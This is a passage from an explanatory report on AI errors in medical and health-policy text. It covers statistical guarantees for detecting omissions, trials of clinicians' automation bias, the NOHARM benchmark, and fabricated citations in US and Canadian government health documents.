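100 × *R* ≤ 9.1

*R* ≤ 0.091

So the observed loss must be at most 9.1%. These invented results show how the choice works:

| Threshold | Sentences flagged per summary | Summaries with a missed hallucination, out of 100 | Loss after correction |
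|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 15 | 15.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 10 | 10.9% |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 9 | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 5 | 5.9% |

The method picks a threshold of 0.6 because 0.5 gives a loss of exactly 10% on the labelled documents, which leaves no margin for chance. The required margin shrinks as the number of labelled documents grows. With 1,000, the observed loss could be as high as 9.91% and still meet the target. With only eight, no threshold could meet it, because even a perfect result would give 1 ÷ 9, or 11.1%.

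The guarantee doesn't require GPT-5-mini's scores to be accurate. Poor scores just mean more flags. It does depend on several other conditions:

- **Similar documents.** The new document must come from the same population as the labelled ones, so that any of them could equally well have been the new one. A different hospital or type of document can break this condition, as can a new model writing the summaries.
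- **A well-behaved loss.** The loss must stay between 0 and 1, and raising the threshold must never increase it.
- **Correct labels.** CARE's labels came from GPT-5, so the guarantee covers errors as GPT-5 defines them. When two clinicians labelled 46 documents, CARE flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinations.

Even when these conditions are met, the guarantee holds only on average. A hospital could achieve a 10% target overall while CARE missed hallucinations in 40% of summaries for a small group of patients with unusual diseases.

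### Why omissions are harder to control

Detecting a hallucination takes one score, but detecting an omission takes two, because a sentence in the source has to be both important and missing from the summary. The simple rule above sets a threshold for only one score. When Bedi and colleagues used it to set the threshold for importance and added an untested threshold for coverage, the average share of omissions missed was 19% to 50%, well above their target of 15%.

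CARE instead uses a related method called Learn-Then-Test. The loss is now the share of a document's omissions that CARE doesn't flag, so missing one out of 20 is a loss of 5%. The researchers list 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the pairs that flag the most. For each pair, they test whether the labelled documents rule out an average loss above 15%, and they stop at the first pair that fails. From the pairs that passed, they choose the one that gives clinicians the least to review.

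The result is a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the average loss is at most 15%. This requires at least 19 labelled documents. If CARE had a 15% chance of failing completely on each document, it would still process 18 without a failure 5.4% of the time (0.85^18), which is too often for 95% confidence. With 19 documents, that probability falls to 4.6%.

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five kinds of text, including research articles:

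| Source | Sentences in the source | Sentences to review | Average share of omissions missed | Documents with a missed omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 7.9 | 2.1 (26%) | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52.0 | 15.2 (29%) | 5.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospital discharge notes | 115.3 | 71.4 (62%) | 10.4% | 63.0% |
| Biomedical research articles | 169.3 | 122.4 (72%) | 7.4% | 55.9% |
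| All notes from a hospital stay | 358.5 | 235.8 (66%) | 9.1% | 93.6% |

CARE met its target every time, but for long documents it left reviewers with a great deal of text to check. To look for omissions in the summary of a research article, a reviewer would have to read 122 of the article's 169 sentences. Even then, CARE would have missed at least one omission in more than half of the articles. To check the same summary for hallucinations, the reviewer would read about one sentence out of 13.

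CARE may also fail to meet the target when judged by an individual clinician's standards. In a sample of 15 conversations labeled by two clinicians, it missed 6.7% of omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's.

In a small trial, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of conversations and discharge notes, about half of them with CARE, software that flags omissions. Without CARE, they found 50.4% of the omissions, even though they were looking for them. With CARE, either the clinician or the software identified 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. But that figure counts every omission CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The share that clinicians found themselves rose to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance, and an automated check found that editing reduced omissions by a similar amount with and without CARE. The trial therefore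 provides little evidence that the flags improved the final summaries.

### What carries over to research summaries

The basic method should work for research. A system would rank what the source contains by importance, check whether the summary covers it, and use labelled examples to decide how much to flag. A model could train on the thousands of reviews Cochrane has published, learning which findings from the included trials the reviewers chose to report, much as OmitEHR learned from clinicians.

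The biggest obstacle is that a research question has no single source text. OmitEHR and CARE can detect an omission only if the missing fact is in the documents they receive. If a search misses both of the year-long trials that show a painkiller causes bleeding, they have no sentence about bleeding to rank, and a summary of the remaining trials could pass every check. A guarantee of missing at most 15% of omissions would apply only to the trials the search found. Reviewers would have to measure the search's recall separately.

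How important a fact is also depends on the question. Kahl and colleagues point out that emergency physicians and primary care physicians need different things from the same record, and they suspect that using one prompt for both caused some of the omissions. In research summaries, importance varies even more. In the RECOVERY trial of dexamethasone, the result for patients who needed no breathing support is essential to a doctor treating mild covid-19 but matters much less to one running an intensive care unit. OmitEHR's ranking does not account for who is asking or why, and Lin and colleagues describe adding the clinical question as a direct next step.

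Published abstracts are also a poor guide to importance. In CARE's test on research articles, GPT-5 used a human-written abstract to identify the important sentences. If the abstract left out side effects, a detector based on it could treat them as unimportant. A model trained on old reviews could do the same with harms that trials rarely report.

The requirement for similar documents will also be hard to meet. A hospital produces thousands of similar discharge summaries, so 100 labelled ones may represent the next one fairly well, but 100 labelled summaries about heart drugs may not represent a summary about a new vaccine. Labelling is also expensive, because an expert has to read all the trials behind each summary to know what is missing.

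The task would be much easier with a shorter list of what to look for, which Cochrane's "summary of findings" tables already provide. Each table covers up to seven outcomes that the reviewers chose to fit the question. For each outcome, software could check whether a summary reports the outcome, the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. That would mean about 20 checks instead of 122 sentences to read. This would not detect a missing trial or an unexpected harm, and it would work only where somebody had drawn up the list before the model wrote the summary.

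## Whether clinicians notice the errors

If no software has checked a summary, the clinician reading it may be the last person who can catch an error before it affects a patient. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes clinicians less likely to notice errors. Researchers study this bias by planting errors in AI advice and observing how doctors respond.

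### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In summer 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate LLM output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

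Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They looked at the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

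These averages seem to cover all six patients. If so, and if both groups did equally well on the three patients with unaltered advice, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the other three.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the 14-point loss was automation bias. The loss combines the effect of misleading advice with the effect of not getting good advice. Even a doctor who spotted every planted error and relied on their own judgement would have had less help than a doctor who got the right answer from ChatGPT.

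*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so it misled some of them. The paper also reports that correct advice made a right decision ten times more probable, but this is presumably another odds ratio, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

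*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the test with the largest effect, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

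Some studies report much lower rates, partly because they use a different denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 12 harmful adoptions of a wrong AI answer in a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted observations, a rate of 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate was about 10% when pathologists were shown a wrong answer.

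### When the wrong answer has a citation

None of those experiments tested AI advice that cited sources, as most research summaries now do. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a retrieval system for dermatology. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

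Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported it:

| | Saw a supporting citation | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

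Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases where the citation appeared supportive. They kept it in the other 34.8%, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citation may not have caused all of the switching. A physician who was unsure to begin with might be more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch answers.

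CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and 65.8% of the others, so trusting a supported answer was sensible on average. But a physician who learns from experience that answers with supporting citations are usually right will have little reason to suspect one that is wrong.

Reading the source passages did not protect the physicians from the errors either. The relevant sentences were highlighted, and the physicians had to rate every passage before giving a final answer. A busy doctor would rarely check that carefully. Chanda and colleagues think the usual problem is that a passage covers the right disease or drug but lacks the evidence needed to settle the question. Every physician saw the highlighting, so the study can't show whether it helped.

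### Fluent wording and time pressure

The review experts' worry about authoritative-sounding prose is still plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly. A direct test would compare how many doctors accept the same false claim when it is worded confidently and when it is worded hesitantly.

There is a little evidence on time pressure, but it comes from pathology software, not generated text. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), about 7% of cases showed automation bias in its purest form. Time pressure did not make this bias more frequent, but it did seem to make it more severe, because participants' answers moved closer to the AI's wrong ones. With so few cases of automation bias, the experiment could easily have missed an increase in frequency.

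Whether clinicians notice an error may depend more on how hard the answer is to check than on how much time they have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to AI when its output was harder to verify. A claim about what twenty trials found is very hard to verify.

### Warnings and explanations

Warning physicians that AI advice may be wrong can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six patient cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of the six. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families.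 The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

The physicians received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have caused the gain. The test may also overstate how well the traffic light works. Three other LLMs may easily detect an error that a researcher inserted but miss one they would have made themselves, which would put a green light beside a wrong answer.

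The evidence on explanations is harder to read. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

| Advice | Accuracy compared with no AI (95% CI) | Gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when it was wrong |
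|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis only | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors. The last column gives little support for that, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Any advantage of the reasoning may come from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the patients correctly when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this difference. But the advantage was no longer significant when the team looked only at patients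 for whom GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

The result for ranked lists is more worrying for readers of summaries. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. They cite older psychological research in which people shown a branching diagram of possible causes underestimated what it left out.

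### Errors of omission in clinical advice

Omissions are probably harder to notice than the wrong answers tested in the trials above. In a test of the omission detector CARE, clinicians working without it found only half of the omissions.

A benchmark called NOHARM measures how often LLM advice leaves out something that matters to a patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started with real written consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about a patient. They chose 100, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to protect privacy. For these cases they listed 4,249 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9:

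- **7 to 9:** the doctor should do it, so leaving it out is a harm of omission.
- **4 to 6:** the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain, so neither choice counts as a harm.
- **1 to 3:** the doctor should not do it, so recommending it is a harm of commission.

An error is severe if the action scored 9 or 1 from all three raters. Without unanimity, it drops to moderate.

In the first version, from December 2025, the worst of 31 models made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 9%. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of severe errors but only about half of all harmful errors. The high share of omissions among severe errors is partly due to the benchmark's design, since omissions would account for 63.9% of severe errors even for a program that picked actions at random.

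Wu and colleagues revised the study in mid-2026 and added newer models. In the revised version, the share of cases with a severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions made up over 80% of severe errors. Search tools built for clinicians did better than general-purpose models. The best current systems are probably safer than those of 2025, but the figures from the two versions are not directly comparable. A baseline that always recommends doing nothing had a severe error in about 29% of cases in the first version and 37% in the second, so the scoring must have changed.

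The omission figures may be too high because the LLM that marks the answers often counts an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it. Wu and colleagues accept that some of these omissions are errors only if a doctor treats the answer as a complete plan. They also describe the rates as indicators for a selected set of cases, not rates of harm to real patients.

### Doctors make mistakes without AI too

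Wu and colleagues found that every LLM in their benchmark did better than doing nothing, which is sometimes the real alternative to AI advice where specialists are scarce. They also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six of the benchmark cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans written with GPT-5.4 scored significantly higher than those written without AI.

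In that study, underuse of the assistant was a bigger problem than over-reliance. Many physicians made little use of it, and those who did use it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. They often left out good recommendations it gave them. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4.

Other trials have given mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning among doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. *AI Consilium* summarises that trial and several later ones. In one later trial, GPT-4 improved decisions about patient care, but the doctors took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming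 their own. Pooled results also favour doctors with AI on average, though many of the studies have a high risk of bias, and publication bias is likely.

The dermatology study shows why average accuracy can improve even when doctors accept many wrong answers. Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the 171 cases where CORA was right and they were wrong, and in 35.4% of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong and they were right. At those rates, the advice would do more harm than good only if the second situation were more than about 1.8 times as common as the first (64.3 ÷ 35.4), and it was much rarer.

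The reply gives good reason to let doctors use accurate AI tools, but little reason to rely on doctors to catch the remaining errors. The calculation also gives every question equal weight, even though a single new error about a dangerous drug could outweigh several corrections on minor points.

### Advice about a patient is not a summary of research

Almost all of the evidence on whether clinicians notice errors comes from advice on diagnosis or treatment. No trial appears to have given clinicians AI-written summaries of research, some with a false statement deliberately added or a treatment's harm left out, and recorded what they then decided to prescribe.

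Doctors might notice fewer errors in summaries of health evidence than in the diagnostic trials, where they had the patient's details and could compare the AI's answer with their own. Someone who reads a summary of 20 trials usually hasn't read the trials themselves. The headache specialists did find misinterpretations in AI summaries, but they knew the literature well, and the organisers had asked them to look for flaws.

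A summary usually affects a patient less directly than a diagnosis does. A doctor who reads that a drug works still has to consider the patient's other illnesses, the local guideline and perhaps a pharmacist's objection, and any of these could keep an error in the summary from affecting treatment.

Doctors may also behave differently in a clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors received material from a chatbot before a consultation. Software could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of doctors who did not receive the material, which suggests that they were not copying the chatbot's text. This result does not show whether they would have noticed a mistake in the text.

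### What clinicians report

Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 people between September and December 2024 and received 70 complete responses. Only 23 of the 75 were physicians. Most of the others were medical researchers or data analysts.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, 37 of the survey's 70 respondents (53%) had encountered a medical hallucination. The figure usually quoted from the survey is 91.8%, which can't be a share of all 70 because no whole number out of 70 rounds to that percentage.

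Neither figure shows how often LLMs hallucinate. The survey counted people, and 40 of them used these tools every day. If one answer in 200 contained a hallucination that a reader would notice, the chance that someone who had read 500 answers had met at least one would be:

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92

So a survey result of about 92% would be compatible with an error rate of 0.5%. It would also be compatible with a much higher one, because respondents can report only the hallucinations they recognised. People who have had trouble with LLMs, or who use them a lot, may also be more likely to answer a voluntary survey about them.

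In the survey, 51 respondents said they checked other sources when they encountered a hallucination, and 11 said they ignored the output. When asked whether LLMs were affecting patients' health, 21 said yes, 15 said no and 22 were unsure.

### Why harm may go unrecorded

Public health bodies may be unable to see this kind of harm, because they would learn of it only if somebody recognised that an AI-written text was wrong, connected it to a decision and reported it. Suppose a summary of the migraine review leaves out the liver damage, a doctor prescribes the tablet and the patient's liver fails. The medical record will contain a prescription and a known side effect. Unless the doctor remembers the summary and checks it, nobody will have a reason to mention the summary.

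Users' opinions are unlikely to reveal errors that clinicians miss. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) collected details of 6,233 medical chatbots that people had built with ChatGPT and published in OpenAI's store. About 91% had no user ratings. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy had no real correlation with the number of conversations or the reviews. The researchers scored accuracy by asking each chatbot the same clinical question five times, which is limited evidence of its accuracy and could hide a modest correlation. But most users probably cannot judge a medical answer, and the researchers call the lack of scrutiny a systemic blind spot.

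The experiments leave the same gap, because nearly all of them use written cases and measure scores. Spitzer and colleagues list the lack of patient outcomes as a limitation of their study. The lack of recorded injuries is therefore weak evidence of how many have occurred. To find out, hospitals would have to record which AI-written text a clinician read before making a decision, so that investigators could compare it with its sources after something went wrong.

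## Nonexistent studies in government health documents

Governments publish many of the documents behind their health policies, often with references that anybody can look up, whereas it is hard to trace which summary a doctor read before writing a prescription. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI hallucinations caused trouble for governments. A sixth, from the US, has an unusually detailed record because it went to court and the plaintiffs filed an account of how they had checked each reference.

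### Grants for teaching "body literacy"

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), written by Judge Christopher Cooper, explains that Congress has funded local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy since 2010, and that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) distributes the money. By law, three-quarters of the grant money (Tier 1) is for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. The rest (Tier 2) is for developing and testing new ones.

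On 23 June 2026, HHS published two funding notices, one for each tier, totaling about $72 million. Applicants now had to include abstinence education and promote "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body functions. The required lessons included the pros and cons of suppressing the ovaries to manage menstrual problems.

Three days later, HHS cancelled 53 of the 67 existing grants, worth roughly $68 million, according to NOTUS's *Judge Blocks Trump's Abstinence-Only Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*. On 14 July, Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and the sex education organisation SIECUS sued the department.

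### Looking up seven articles

The two notices cited seven articles between them. On 4 July, 11 days after HHS published the notices, a legal assistant working on the case tried to find all seven. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, described the search in a declaration attached to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

The assistant had checked citations for earlier legal briefs. She first pasted each author, title and journal into Google and found exact matches for only two of the seven. For the rest, she went to the publication named in the reference and read through the contents for that issue or year. She then searched the authors' CVs, websites, and PubMed and Google Scholar pages for anything similar.

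| Reference in the notices | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| Hall and others on factors in unintended pregnancy, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2012, pages 1–8 | Not in that issue, whose printed articles start at page 388, and not on Hall's CV |
| Klaus on abstinence and teen fertility awareness, Life Issues Institute, 2004 | Nothing by Klaus on the institute's website |
| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception", *Contraception*, 2012 | A similar title by the same authors, in a different journal |
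| Manhart and others on overlapping sexual partners "Among Adolescents", *American Journal of Public Health*, 2011 | A similar title by Manhart about city residents aged 18 to 39, in a different journal |
| Sinai and others on fertility awareness methods, *Journal of Midwifery & Women's Health*, 2012 | A similar title by Sinai, in a different journal |

The first two references seem invented. The other three look like distorted versions of real ones and are harder to classify. Reviewers in the *Lancet* audit of journal references had to make the same distinction between fabrication and carelessness, and they did not always agree.

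Correcting the journal names would not have fixed these citations. HHS cited the Manhart article in a passage on how adolescents make sexual decisions, but the real study is about adults. The words "Among Adolescents" in the title make it look relevant. HHS cited the Sinai article for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. According to the plaintiffs, the real article reviews how well fertility awareness methods work as family planning and doesn't support that claim. A hurried checker who found the two real papers might have assumed the references were basically sound.

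The count of five out of seven also hides how badly one of the notices did. Talmor's list shows that the Tier 1 notice, the one for proven programmes, cited six of the articles, and the assistant could find only one of them as cited. That one is about the definition of health promotion. The Tier 2 notice cited four articles, of which two were faulty. (Three articles appear in both.)

Talmor was acting for the plaintiffs and relied partly on what the assistant told her, so this was not an independent audit. But anyone can repeat most of the search on the journals' websites, and there is no rebuttal from HHS in Cooper's opinion. The Klaus reference is probably the less certain of the two apparent inventions, because a 2004 publication from a small organisation could have existed and since disappeared from the web.

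### What the judge decided

Cooper ruled on 19 August 2026. He addressed the references in one sentence on page 46 of the 61-page opinion, followed by a quotation from Talmor's declaration. Cooper wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cite studies that appear either not to exist or not to support the claims they are cited for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

Cooper did not find that HHS used AI. The plaintiffs had argued that AI was a reasonable explanation for so many mistakes, but Cooper did not say whether they were right. A hallmark is a typical sign, and careless people also get titles and journals wrong.

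The case also did not depend on the references. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to make reasonable decisions and explain them reasonably, and it lets courts block decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". Cooper concluded that the new policy probably failed this test on many points. HHS had told grantees not to "normalize" teenage sexual activity but had not defined the term, so Hennepin County could only guess why the department had cancelled its grant. HHS had also required all grantees to provide abstinence education without explaining why or addressing the weak evidence for it, although Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for that purpose. Cooper compared this to spending a general fund for college sports entirely on bobsledding. HHS had also cut Tier 1 grants from five years to two without explaining why it no longer thought shorter grants would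 give programmes too little time.

Even the argument against body literacy would hold without the faulty references. HHS acknowledged in its own notice a "near absence" of standards for teaching the subject, and an expert for the plaintiffs could not identify an eligible programme built around it, so there was no proven programme to repeat. Cooper would probably have reached the same result if all seven references had been correct.

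The ruling is also preliminary. Cooper decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win, and noted that conclusions reached quickly and without the full record could change. While the case continues, HHS may not apply the new policy, including through the two notices. But the ruling does not restore the grants HHS cancelled in June. Cooper was not sure the court had the power to restore them, because the grants might count as contracts, and disputes over government contracts belong in a different court.

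### Headlines that went further

Some news coverage omitted these qualifications, much as LLM summaries of trials do. The headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) describes an order Cooper never gave, since the injunction concerns grant policy and does not limit AI use. Raw Story's *Judge humiliates RFK Jr. over filing loaded with AI-generated studies* (2026) presents AI use as a fact. It also calls the grant notices a legal filing, which wrongly suggests that HHS submitted fake references to a court.

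HealthDay (2026) was more careful and explained that a preliminary injunction does not decide who wins. But it attributed the count of faulty references to Cooper, who was quoting the plaintiffs' lawyer. It also said the ruling might block funding cuts to readers' local programmes, which is misleading for the 53 programmes that had already lost their grants. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) correctly reported that the cancelled grants, in more than two dozen states, would stay cancelled unless the administration chose to reinstate them.

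### The department's position

HHS argued mainly that the court should not hear the case. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) described the notices as invitations to apply for money. HHS argued that it had therefore not yet made a final decision that anyone could challenge, and that any harm was speculative. Cooper disagreed, because the notices already determined which programmes were eligible.

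HHS told the court that it was too early for a full discussion of whether the policy was reasonable. It also argued that the law allows a department to change its priorities without showing that the new ones are better. The plaintiffs objected in Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) that HHS "hardly" defended the policy itself. HHS did not respond to *The Washington Post*'s request for comment on the ruling, according to HealthDay.

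At the hearing, a government lawyer suggested that not all teaching would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper rejected this because the notices contained no such exception, and a court may consider only the reasons an agency gave when it made its decision. For the same reason, HHS probably could not defend the notices by producing better studies in court. It would have to consider the new evidence and decide again.

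In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) gave the two sides until 1 September to propose a schedule for the rest of the case. HHS could appeal against the injunction or issue new notices under the old rules. There appears to be no public record of a later ruling or an appeal.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025, the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, from a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A week later, reporters at NOTUS revealed that seven of the studies it cited did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist credited with one of them, told the reporters she had not written it.

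*The Washington Post* also examined the references. According to HealthDay's summary of its findings, the first version had 522 footnotes, at least 21 of which led to dead web pages, and some references appeared to be AI-generated. A dead link is much weaker evidence than a missing study, since real pages often move or disappear. The stronger sign of AI use was that some web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to links.

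The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and said they did not affect the substance of the report. Formatting problems could explain a broken link or a misplaced date, but not a citation to a paper that its listed author had never heard of. The government posted a corrected version.

Faulty references are much harder to find by chance in a document of this length than in the grant notices. Anyone who looked up two of the six articles in the Tier 1 notice was certain to find a problem, because only one of the six was correct. If seven of 522 footnotes cite nonexistent studies, someone who checks ten at random has only about a 13% chance of finding one. It would take about 49 checks to have an even chance:

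(1 − 49/522)^7 ≈ 0.50

The left-hand side is roughly the probability that the reader checked none of the seven footnotes. The reporters found them within a week because they searched systematically.

### A workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

The problem took much longer to discover in Canada. In May 2025, the province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page health workforce plan, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte almost C$1.6 million. In November, the local news site The Independent reported that at least four of the papers cited in the plan did not seem to exist. As with the US report, a researcher named as an author helped confirm this. Gail Tomblin Murphy, who studies nursing and the health workforce, said the paper listed under her name was not real.

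Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, but not to write the plan. It promised to correct those citations and stood by its recommendations. The cause is clearer here than in the American grant notices, where nobody has publicly established where the references came from.

Deloitte's defence could be correct, because a recommendation can be sound despite a fake reference if other evidence supports it. But if the recommendation stays the same after the fake reference is removed, readers may reasonably ask whether the reference ever influenced it. Somebody may have written the conclusion first and then asked an AI tool for a paper to support it. This is risky even when the tool returns real papers, because a search for support tends to miss contrary studies.

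These cases can't show how common the problem is in government documents. For biomedical journals, an audit of millions of papers found that about one paper in 277 had at least one fabricated reference in early 2026. The government cases, by contrast, came to light because somebody had a reason to look, whether to win a lawsuit or to report on a prominent politician or an expensive contract. A routine guidance document from a small health agency may never get that attention.

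### What a reference check cannot find

The legal assistant did not need medical training to find that a journal issue starts at page 388. The more serious problems in the HHS notices were omissions, and finding them required knowledge of the subject.

Calleen Simon of SIECUS supplied much of the missing evidence on abstinence education in a declaration. Looking up the seven articles would not have revealed any of the evidence Simon cites. It includes a 2017 review of US abstinence-only programmes and a position statement from the Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine, which describes such programmes as not based on evidence. HHS had cancelled King County's grant partly for failing to warn teenagers about health risks of birth control, which it said included later infertility. Simon cites a body of research on fertility after people stop using contraception that contradicts that claim.

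The new Tier 1 notice also does not mention HHS's own Teen Pregnancy Prevention Evidence Review, a process similar to expert peer review that the department previously used to identify proven programmes. This omission would be even harder for an outsider to spot, because someone reading about the programme for the first time would have no reason to expect a reference to the review. An organisation that had applied for earlier grants would notice it at once.

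Omissions are also easier to dispute than citations of nonexistent studies, because it takes judgement to decide whether a notice should have discussed a particular review, while whether an article appears in a particular journal issue is close to a yes-or-no question. SIECUS was a plaintiff and campaigns for comprehensive sex education, so HHS could have challenged Simon's choice of studies, though it offered no contrary evidence at this stage. Cooper accepted that abstinence-only teaching is ineffective in general, but noted that it was not yet clear from the early record whether this holds for every age group or community.

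The plaintiffs could raise these omissions because, under US law, an agency that ignores an important part of a problem can lose in court. That protection works only if somebody has the right to sue, the money to do so and an expert who knows what is missing. A plan or report that does not directly control funding may be much harder to challenge. Suppose a workforce plan recommends bonuses to keep nurses in rural hospitals and cites three real studies in which bonuses worked, but leaves out two larger ones in which they failed. Checking the references would not reveal the omission, and a journalist would learn of it only if a researcher in the field happened to read the plan.

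Correcting fabricated references can make such omissions harder to notice. A document looks more reliable once every link works and every paper exists, even if nobody has searched for the evidence it left out. Governments could make omissions easier to detect by publishing how they searched for studies and why they excluded some of them, as systematic reviewers do. An outsider could then repeat the search and ask about any relevant study the document did not mention.
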